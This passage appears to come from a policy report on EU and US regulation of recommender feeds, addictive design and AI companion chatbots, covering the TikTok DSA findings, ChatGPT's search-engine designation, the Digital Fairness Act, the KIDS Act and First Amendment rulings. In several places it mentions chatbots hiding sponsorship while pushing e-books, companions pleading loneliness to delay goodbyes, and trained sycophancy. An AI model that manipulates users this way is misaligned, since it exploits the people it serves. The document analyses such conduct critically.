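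TikTok rated the severity of the risk as medium-high and its probability as "likely". It put the overall risk at medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. But these ratings cover a whole category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. Because the category is rated as a whole, readers cannot tell how much of the risk comes from the recommender, or whether it is greater for a 14-year-old than for an adult. Isola also finds little information on what TikTok's feed showed people after they watched a first video on a sensitive theme.

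The main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to prevent runs of similar videos on themes that TikTok allows but considers potentially harmful in quantity. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. If dispersion allowed one such video in every four, someone who watched 300 videos a day could still see 75 on these themes daily, or about 2,250 a month, without ever seeing two in a row.

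To support its rating of the remaining risk, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion works on videos that TikTok leaves up, so the number of removals does not measure whether dispersion is effective. TikTok also counts how many people adopt the tools it gives users. This does not measure effectiveness either, because someone can use a tool and still get the same feed.

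Better evidence would measure exposure. TikTok could count how many of the next 100 recommendations are on the same theme after someone watches a sad video, with dispersion on and with it off. Suppose the answers were 24 and 30. Dispersion would then reduce exposure by:

(30 − 24) / 30 = 20%

TikTok appears able to run such a comparison, since it has already tested safety features by withholding them from a control group. But even a clear result would not settle the legal question, because the DSA does not specify whether a 20% reduction is "effective". Regulators would also need to know whether exposure fell among the users who had been most exposed, since the average could fall even if theirs did not.

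Researchers outside the company can measure exposure to some extent. Dittmer describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some expressing suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. The research shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens to real children. TikTok may also point out that researchers running field experiments on feeds have struggled to find lasting effects on the average user's wellbeing. This defence is weaker than it would be under the AI Act, because Article 34 of the DSA covers foreseeable effects, and a company cannot show that it assessed a risk diligently by saying that others found it hard to measure.

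Dittmer criticises the law for making regulators prove that a company's assessment is inadequate when the law itself sets no clear standards. She wants binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet. To prevent rabbit holes, such a standard could limit the share of a feed devoted to one sensitive theme. This would be easier to check than a general duty to reduce risk, but someone would have to decide which themes count. A crude limit could also hide videos by people recovering from an eating disorder.

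### What happens next, and to whom

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision on any of the three sets of findings. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November findings as the fifth against TikTok and notes that none has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company. It argues that the Commission could already intervene. The DSA allows interim measures in urgent cases if the Commission can show a risk of serious damage to users. An earlier dispute over TikTok's advertising records ended in December 2025 with binding commitments instead of a fine.

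Other companies have similar feeds, and officials told Martin that they were looking beyond TikTok. Since May 2024, the Commission has been investigating whether Meta's Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children and lead them into rabbit holes. In October 2025 it asked Snapchat how it keeps out children under 13 and stops the sale of drugs and vapes to minors. Officials described the November findings as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations. If the Commission confirms the findings, other platforms will know much more clearly what Article 35 requires, at least until a court reviews the decision.

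In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Its planned consumer legislation may also let consumers turn off features such as autoplay.

### When a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA has no category for chatbots. The official text, published by the Council of the EU, defines an online platform as a service that stores information provided by users and spreads it to the public at their request. A chatbot's replies do not fit this definition well, because a model writes them and usually only one person sees them. The text defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". A chatbot that searches the web fits this definition much better.

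The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, calling it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

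It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties will cover. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests that asking who is standing in a local election should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still fall within Article 34, which applies to a service's "related systems" as well as the service itself, but they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

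A good practical argument supports the broader reading. The same model can write answers with or without a web search, and ChatGPT may search for one message and not for the next. If training has made the model sycophantic, it may flatter users in either case, so a risk assessment that covered only the searches would omit much of the cause. A company could reply that the legal definition concerns searching and that regulators should not stretch it to cover everything a product does.

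Under the DSA, a search engine must be an intermediary service, and Il Sole 24 Ore questions whether generating text is one at all. *Searching for Answers* (2026), a legal commentary published on Verfassungsblog before the designation, argued for judging chatbots by what they do, but acknowledged that no court had yet applied the definition to generative AI. Platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post. The Next Web points out that if ChatGPT had been classed as a platform, OpenAI might have claimed similar protection for text its own model wrote.

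Designation as a search engine also does not by itself bring ChatGPT under some of the duties most relevant to steering. Articles 25, 27 and 28, which include the ban on manipulative interfaces and the duty to protect minors, apply to online platforms. Article 38 does mention search engines, but the DSA defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses, so it is uncertain what OpenAI would have to offer. The closest equivalent to a feed without profiling might be ChatGPT with its memory switched off.

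Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, told journalists that the strongest obligations do not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependence and manipulative design. OpenAI would still have to assess these risks under the broader reading of Article 34, because they could seriously affect mental wellbeing. The designation has clearer consequences for advertising. OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable record of its adverts. Approved researchers will also be able to request data on systemic risks.

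Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that, according to a Commission source, the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is on X. X already has to assess the risks of its features, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok. The Commission also extended an existing investigation of X's recommender to cover the company's plan to rank posts with Grok.

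The Act is harder to apply to most companion chatbots. An app such as Replika doesn't search the web for its users or publish their posts, so it probably doesn't count as a search engine or a platform. An app that lets people publish characters for others to talk to could count as a platform for that feature, and would then have a duty to protect minors. Its owner would have to assess whether the characters make people dependent only if the app had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

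## EU consumer law and the proposed rules on addictive design and AI companions

The Digital Services Act leaves out many companion apps because they don't publish users' posts or are too small for its strictest duties. Consumer law still covers them, because it applies to any business that deals with consumers in the EU. The main law in force is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a Digital Fairness Act, two months after proposing a KIDS Act for services that children use. No EU legislative text had previously used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

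Neither proposal is law yet, so the 2005 directive applies for now. The European Parliament and the member states had taken no position on the Digital Fairness Act the day after its publication, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Organisations were still submitting feedback on the KIDS Act in December.

### Misleading and aggressive practices

The directive covers what businesses do before, during and after a transaction. A practice is unfair if it fits any one of four descriptions:

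- It misleads people, through false information or by leaving out something they need to know.
- It is aggressive, meaning that it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair people's freedom of choice significantly.
- It falls short of the care people can reasonably expect from a business and materially distorts their behaviour.
- It is on a blacklist of practices that are always unfair.

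For a practice not on the directive's blacklist, an authority must show that it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The AI Act's ban on manipulation uses a similar test but also requires significant harm.

The difference matters for the chatbot that promoted sponsored e-books, which probably did too little harm for the AI Act's ban to apply. Under the directive, hiding the sponsorship is probably a misleading omission, and the experiment is good evidence that the sales talk changed decisions. The blacklist also includes hiding that someone paid for a higher place in search results, which might cover a chatbot's recommendations. Consumer law lets businesses sell hard if they are honest and don't apply undue pressure, so a chatbot that clearly labelled its sponsored books would be in a much stronger legal position, even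 if it influenced people almost as much.

These rules are harder to apply to AI companions. The blacklist bans one kind of emotional appeal, in which a trader explicitly tells consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A companion that says it will be lonely makes a similar appeal, but it has no livelihood and may not be selling anything at that moment. An authority would have to argue that the plea is misleading, because the software feels nothing, or that it is undue influence, meaning the exploitation of a position of power to put pressure on someone.

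Esposito and Ferreira (2025) argue in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* that addictive interfaces in general are already unlawful, either as undue influence or under the directive's general test. They say these designs exploit the brain's dopamine cycle, reduce people's autonomy and can harm their health. The undue influence argument depends on power over the user. A companion may well have that power over someone who has confided in it for a year, but it is less obvious what power autoplay has over someone who opened the app ten minutes ago.

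A further obstacle is that scrolling may not count as a transactional decision, which the directive defines as a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or using a contractual right. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this broadly, and held in 2013 that it includes the decision to enter a shop. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission went further and included the decision to keep scrolling through a feed, but the guidance does not bind courts. The law firm William Fry says only that the directive may apply to certain addictive features if they influence transactional decisions.

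### How rational is the average consumer?

EU courts describe the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Few people meet that standard when using their phones late at night. If regulators applied it literally, a company could defend almost any dark pattern by arguing that a careful person would have noticed it.

The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Compass Banca* in November 2024. An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance and had customers sign for both at once. Italy's competition authority considered this aggressive because customers could easily think they needed the insurance to get the loan. An Italian court asked whether the average consumer should be treated as someone with limited rationality, who relies on mental shortcuts and responds to how a seller frames an offer.

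The Court kept the traditional description but held that it does not rule out the possibility that constraints such as cognitive biases impair a person's decisions. Offering the two products together was not automatically aggressive, or even unfair. An authority must show that the practice was likely to distort behaviour in the circumstances of the case. If it shows this, it may order the lender to leave a reasonable period between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work.

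In steering cases, an authority can therefore rely on evidence of how people respond to a design, but it cannot simply cite a bias from a psychology textbook. This limit is sensible because the effects of nudges vary so much. The best evidence would often be the company's own A/B tests. The remedy, a pause between two signatures, is also relevant to feeds, where a pause between videos would serve much the same purpose.

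### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would keep the substance of the 2005 directive but turn it into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. This change is mainly about enforcement, since the Commission can enforce only directly applicable rules, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. The Commission could then investigate the most widespread infringements itself (Article 30(4)) and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Article 35(6)). For cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

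A new chapter would add nearly twenty specific obligations. Breaking any of them would be unfair in itself (Article 5(4)(c)), so an authority would not have to prove separately that a business was careless or that anyone's decision changed. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force (Article 40), which is a short time for companies to redesign their interfaces.

Under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a clarification of how authorities already interpret the directive. It matters a great deal for feeds and companions, which often earn money from people's time rather than purchases. A companion that delays a goodbye by hinting that it has more to say hardly distorts behaviour enough for the AI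 Act's ban, but under Article 3(3) the user's decision to stay would be enough to bring in the rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Cliffhangers also persuade people to stay, so applying those rules would still require distinguishing a false hint from an interesting story.

The 2005 directive gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal refers to disability instead of infirmity, and adds any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. The wording could cover a recent bereavement, and perhaps severe loneliness, which the Commission does not count as a vulnerability under the AI Act's ban on exploitation. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes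 in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness may all change how someone responds to commercial pressure. But the gravity requirement is strict, and few courts would consider an ordinary bad evening grave enough, even though a feed can take advantage of one.

**Deceptive interfaces.** Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. Its wording is close to the DSA's ban, but it covers every trader with an online interface, including companion apps, and has no exception for practices that consumer law or the GDPR covers. An annex lists ten dark patterns that are always illegal, including fake notifications, false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and repeated requests to reverse a decision. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), separate rules would require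 companies to let people cancel subscriptions online in a few clicks. Companies could then no longer make people phone to cancel, which is the standard example of a dark pattern.

The Commission could add to the blacklist without a new law (Article 10(3)). Under the directive, only the legislature can do this, and designers can invent new tricks faster than it can ban them. The Commission's power could be challenged, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the member states, and a new outright ban may count as one. Sibony and colleagues want to extend the power to the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops.

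**Adverts and prices.** Article 12 prohibits adverts based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or uses sensitive data such as health information. It does not apply to online platforms that already have similar duties under the DSA, so it would matter most for other services. These may include ChatGPT, which matches adverts to users' past chats and which the Commission has designated as a search engine. Article 13 prohibits personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

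Neither article obliges traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also favours companies that don't try to find out. For example, a pricing model could learn to charge desperate people more without anyone at the company knowing. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not include it. Targeting anxious teenagers would break Article 12, but targeting lonely adults might not, unless their loneliness amounted to health data. Where Article 12 did not apply, an authority would have to rely on the general rules.

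### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (which reward people for returning every day) and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let people turn off these features if they were designed for this purpose or if the company could reasonably foresee this effect. Nobody would have to prove intent, so the rule could cover a habit-forming feature that a company discovered through A/B tests.

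The Commission considered requiring companies to switch such features off for everyone by default, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and users' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the decision leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from. She compares the result to cookie banners, where companies made refusing difficult and people came to blame the privacy rules for the inconvenience.

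Suppose, purely for illustration, that autoplay keeps each user watching for an extra 20 minutes a day. If it is on by default and 5% of users turn it off, the average saving across all users is:

0.05 × 20 = 1 minute a day

If it is off by default and 40% turn it on, the saving is:

0.60 × 20 = 12 minutes a day

Both rules involve the same feature and the same choice. Under the second rule, anyone who wants autoplay could turn it on with one click, so the rule would inconvenience them little. It would affect companies much more, since they would lose twelve times as much viewing as under the first rule.

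Public support for the stricter rule is harder to judge. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. But consultation respondents are not a representative sample, and this figure leaves out those who opposed EU action.

The Commission's position is also in tension with its case against TikTok, in which it criticised screen-time tools that users could easily dismiss. Article 17 would mostly give people another tool. One possible explanation is that the Commission prefers a lighter rule for small services, which Article 17 would also cover. The DSA's risk duties apply only to very large services.

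Companies might even use an off switch to excuse a feature that is otherwise illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features under Article 17 could also be illegal under Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices, and wants the text to make clear that providing a switch is no defence. Article 29 bans any design that undermines compliance with the new chapter, so a company could not hide the switch deep in its menus, but it could still leave autoplay on by default and rely on most people not changing it.

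### Agents that buy

A shopping agent can buy products as well as recommend them. Article 26 would apply to companies that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts without human intervention. On first use, consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a maximum price) or none. They could change this choice at any time.

Article 26(4)(b) makes an exception for conflicts of interest. If anyone pays the agent's provider for proposing a contract, or the provider has some other conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) compares this to a duty of loyalty, the obligation of a human agent to put the client first. For example, an agent told to reorder coffee for less than €15 without asking could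 do so unless a roaster were paying its provider to propose the order, in which case it would have to disclose the payment and ask first.

The e-book experiment suggests that disclosure alone may not help much. But Article 26 also puts agents funded by commissions at a commercial disadvantage. An agent that keeps interrupting the user is less convenient than one that doesn't, so providers have a reason to charge for subscriptions instead of taking commissions. This incentive could do more to prevent steering than the disclosure itself. The rule does not cover chatbots that recommend products but leave the buying to the user, or agents that deal in financial services.

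### The KIDS Act

The KIDS Act would apply to social media, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores, chatbots and AI companions. It would set a minimum age for social media and stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

Much depends on the word "solely". A feed that gave 99% of the weight to watch time and 1% to topics the child had chosen would not rely solely on engagement, but it would order videos in almost the same way as one that did. A regulator would need to check the weights, which platforms seldom publish.

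*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the Commission proposes rules on how chatbots behave instead of a similar minimum age for using them. A child too young for a social network could therefore still confide in a chatbot. In a June survey of 970 French children and teenagers, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while their parents estimated 26%. Of the users in this age group, 14% said they confided in it.

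Article 14 would apply to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. According to Roeingh, its main duties are these:

- Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, systems may not reuse information from a minor's earlier interactions, except where this is necessary for safety.
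- Providers must assess the risks before release and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring them afterwards.

A social network, video platform or game that includes a chatbot may not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her statement is stronger than the wording Roeingh quotes, which targets relationships likely to create dependence and allows a friendly manner.

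It makes sense for the rules to cover general chatbots, because children confide in ChatGPT as well as in dedicated AI companions. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* supports putting both under one set of rules. However, limits designed for AI companions would then also apply to chatbots that help with homework.

### The memory problem

Memory can make an AI companion seem like someone who knows the user. Roeingh imagines one that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message is alarming, but over months the child may come to rely on it instead of on other people. Tests with user profiles suggest that memory may also make a chatbot more sycophantic. There is a reasonable case for limiting memory.

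A chatbot without memory also poses risks. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and asks an ordinary question the next day, the chatbot will respond as it would to any other user. The safety exception is meant to address this, but providers would have to decide what information to keep.

Suppose that one conversation in 200 contains a real warning sign, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations:

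- 500 contain a warning sign, and the detector flags 450 of them.
- 99,500 do not, and the detector flags 1,990 of them.

The provider would keep information from 2,440 conversations, of which 18% contained a real warning. It would hold sensitive notes on many children who were never at risk, and would still miss 50 conversations that mattered. But it would not keep nearly 98% of what children said, so it would intrude much less than full memory.

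The safety exception is harder to apply when no single conversation looks serious. A child who mentions skipping lunch once is probably just busy, but one who mentions it every few days for two months may be ill. A system can notice that pattern only by keeping remarks that seemed harmless at the time. Providers will miss such cases if regulators read the exception narrowly, but a broad reading could let them justify storing nearly everything.

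One option is to separate the two uses of memory. A safety system could keep a limited record of past conversations and look for patterns, while the model that writes the replies would start afresh each time. The model would receive an instruction, such as to suggest talking to a trusted adult, only when there was cause for concern. The companion could not then bring up a favourite song to seem close to the child. This would not remove the problem entirely, because a safety message that begins by asking how the child feels after last night could also make the companion seem like a caring friend. The safety record would also contain health data, which the GDPR protects strictly.

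The limit's effect could depend on two further details. First, it applies by default, which suggests that someone could switch memory on. If children could do this themselves, a companion might ask them to, and they might find it hard to refuse. Second, the limit depends on what counts as a separate conversation. If an app keeps all of a user's exchanges with a character in one continuous thread, its provider could argue that there are no earlier conversations to which the limit applies.

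The loss is clearer for a homework helper. A chatbot that remembered a pupil's trouble with fractions could start from there next time, but under Article 14 the pupil might have to explain it again. A narrower rule might allow memory for schoolwork and block it for personal matters, though children often mix the two in one conversation.

### Does existing law already cover this?

Critics of new legislation argue that the EU already has enough rules. The abstract of PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published before the proposal, lists consumer law, the DSA, the GDPR and broadcasting law as already partly covering many of these practices. Esposito and Ferreira's argument that addictive interfaces are already illegal could also support the critics' view.

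Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that such design has kept spreading because regulators have to establish unfairness through complex assessments. The table compares what an authority has to show under each rule.

| Rule | A changed decision? | Significant harm? | What else it must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Yes | Yes, or reasonably likely | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique |
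| 2005 directive, outside the blacklist | Yes, or likely | No | Deception, pressure or a lack of proper care |
| Digital Fairness Act, blacklist of interfaces | No | No | The design is on the list |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | No | No | A feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use, with no off switch |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 on dependence | No | No | A simulated relationship likely to create dependence |

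The case for new legislation is strongest for the blacklist, because an inspector can check in seconds whether a box is pre-ticked, whereas proving that it changed people's decisions could take an experiment. The consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal because it provides clearer guardrails (BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*). Before the proposal was published, DSA Observatory (2026) called for the blacklist to include addictive designs as well as deceptive ones, which would have made the rules on addictive design equally easy to check. Under Articles 17 and 14, by contrast, an authority no longer has to prove a changed decision, but it has to decide what counts as compulsive use or emotional dependence.

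### What counts as addictive

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) rejects addictive design as a category. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that such design features cause addiction. It also argues that defining these features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

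The first point is weaker than it sounds, because Article 17 is about compulsive or excessive use, not a medical condition. A law can require an off switch without a diagnosis, just as consumer law bans false countdowns without a medical finding. The comparison with books is stronger. Novelists also want readers to stay up late, and television channels have long run one programme straight into the next. A feed differs because it tests what holds each person's attention and adjusts, but autoplay and streaks can work without personalisation, so this difference does not justify all of Article 17.

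A more workable definition of "excessive" use is more than the person wanted. Suppose people say in advance that they want to spend 30 minutes a day on an app, then spend 50 with autoplay on and 38 with it off. Autoplay accounts for 12 of the 20 unwanted minutes. A company could run this test by adding one question to an ordinary experiment. The test is imperfect because people may understate how much they want to watch, and someone who planned to watch for half an hour may be glad to have stayed for a good film. But it judges the feature by the user's own standard, so neither the company nor the regulator has to decide how much viewing is too much.

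### What counts as dependence

Emotional dependence is harder to define. Roeingh points out that a companion that comforts a lonely teenager is useful partly because the teenager becomes attached to it. Warning signs include the companion acting upset when the child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing the child away from other people. But a chatbot that is always kind and agreeable can feel like a friend without claiming to be one. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old very differently.

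Much of this behaviour comes from training, which Article 14 does not expressly mention. Roeingh sees a potential gap here, but it may be small because the duty applies to how the system behaves, whatever the cause. A provider whose model learned to plead with children could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had programmed it to. Companies can at least make that argument under the AI Act, because it uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative".

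The larger difficulty is that providers must assess the risk before release, while dependence may take months to develop. The best trials so far have lasted only weeks and mostly involved adults, and testing a potentially harmful companion on children would be unethical. Providers could instead test for behaviour that seems likely to produce dependence. They could have a simulated child say goodbye a thousand times and count how often the companion tries to keep the conversation going, or have the child mention an argument with a friend and see whether the companion encourages the child to make up with them. Such tests can't show that a system is harmless, but frequent attempts to keep the child talking would be a good reason not to release it.

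If a provider runs these tests itself, it also chooses which ones to run. The Future of Life Institute therefore wants the protections to be clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice. Exempting small enterprises from monitoring after release is also risky. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A team of that size can run a companion app with a large young audience on another company's model, and dependence is likely to become visible only after release. An exemption based on the number of children who use an app would fit the risk better than one based on the provider's size.

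## Rules and court cases in the United States and China

China and several American states already have rules on addictive design and AI companions, while the EU is still debating its proposals. California and New York have passed laws on personalised feeds for children and on companion chatbots. Platforms have challenged the feed laws as limits on free speech, and the outcome depends largely on whether courts treat ranking as speech. China's regulators face no comparable challenge and have imposed much broader duties.

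### Children's feeds in California and New York

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, bans giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)*. The law defines such a feed as one that selects or orders other users' posts using information about the user or their device. It exempts search results and posts from accounts the child has asked to see. Children's accounts are private by default and limit access to a personalised feed to one hour a day unless a parent changes the setting. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

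Until the end of 2026, the restrictions cover only users whom a platform knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, a platform must apply them to every user in California unless it knows or has reasonably determined that the user is an adult.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act similarly limits children's feeds to posts from accounts they follow and bans platforms from sending them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent consents (WIND's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape*). The state's Attorney General enforces the Act and published the final rules in July 2026. They cover services where algorithmic feeds account for at least 20% of user activity (Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026)). Platforms will have to check the age of users who claim to be adults, for example with an identity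 document, a video or a cross-check of their email address and phone number (PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026)).

California's definition of an addictive feed depends on whether the feed uses personal data, so nobody has to prove that it is addictive. This makes the law easier to enforce than the EU's proposed rule on features that encourage "compulsive" use. But the law also covers a feed that helps a child find chess lessons, and it permits an endless newest-first feed of the accounts a child follows. The Meta trial suggests that such a feed would at least reduce the time people spend on the platform, though the trial's participants were not children.

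### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging sexual behaviour. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

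New York's AI companion law also requires a procedure for responding to suicide risk. It requires a notice at the start, and every three hours of continued use, telling both adults and children that they are not talking to a human. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

| Law | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 (feeds) | Attorney General | Partly blocked; limits on personalised feeds upheld in August, under appeal |
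| New York SAFE for Kids Act (feeds) | Attorney General | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 (companions) | Injured users | In force since January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Attorney General | In force since November 2025 |

Both companion laws deal with emergencies better than with dependence. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would reach only extremely heavy users. Neither law specifically stops a companion chatbot from urging users to stay when they say goodbye. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement, which was the part of the bill closest to the EU's proposed rules.

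### Is ranking a feed a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. The platforms' argument against laws on feeds runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects people who express themselves by selecting and arranging what others say.
2. A platform does this when it ranks posts.
3. A law that stops a platform from ranking posts as it chooses therefore restricts the platform's own speech.
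4. The state has to justify any law that restricts speech.
5. So the state has to justify its limits on ranking, and a court must strike them down if it cannot.

The first premise is well established. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from politicians it had criticised. In 1995 it ruled that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers include a group whose message they did not want to convey.

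The second premise is disputed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds. But in a footnote, it left open whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Such a feed may arrange posts without expressing anything.

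Even if ranking is speech, a state can still regulate it if the law survives the scrutiny that courts apply. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass "strict scrutiny", meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that applies regardless of content faces the easier "intermediate scrutiny" and needs only to be reasonably well tailored to an important interest.

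The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied both tests to SB 976 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a case brought by an internet trade association. The court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from children by default. It considered the rule content-based because a platform could show a post but not say how many people liked it, and it reasoned that the state could instead have encouraged platforms to offer filters voluntarily. The court did not block the private-account rule, because that rule applied to every post regardless of its message.

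The court did not decide whether personalised feeds are speech. It described a spectrum, from algorithms that promote a platform's own message to those that give users what they appear to want. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. On that view, X may have weakened its constitutional position by removing every manually designed feature from its ranking and relying on a trained model to determine relevance.

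### A mirror or a message

The Ninth Circuit would not let the trade association argue this point for its members, because each algorithm is different. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (5 August 2026), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the limits on personalised feeds while the cases continue.

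The companies said their feeds convey a message, roughly that "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that a prediction of what will hold someone's attention is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform that bans hate speech has judged it to be bad, but one that shows someone cat videos has only predicted that this person will watch them. The companies also argued that moderation and personalisation are too closely linked to separate. Davila found that they can be separated, because each system first removes or demotes posts that break its rules, a step SB 976 does not regulate, and then ranks the rest for each user.

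The companies pointed out that people design these systems and set their goals. Davila did not think that choosing to maximise engagement expresses anything by itself, but that is open to question. A company that weights replies heavily, as in the invented feed of three posts, may have no opinion about the provocative post that rises to the top, but it has decided what kind of response matters. The First Amendment protects a newspaper even if its editor prints whatever sells and does not think celebrity divorces are important. The best defence of Davila's view is probably that the editor knows what she is printing, whereas the platform's staff never see most of the feeds their system produces.

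California's reason for regulating feeds is that they get children to do more of something than they otherwise would. This is compatible with describing a feed as a mirror, since a slot machine can also change behaviour without expressing an opinion. But the mirror metaphor is misleading if the feed also changes what users want, as simulations of recommenders suggest it could.

Children have speech rights, including the right to receive information. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief on this point by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups. Calvert (2026) similarly objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. Davila answered that they can still search for anything on the platform. That is true, but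 people can only search for what they already know to look for. A teenager in a small town might never think to search for a community that a recommender would have shown them.

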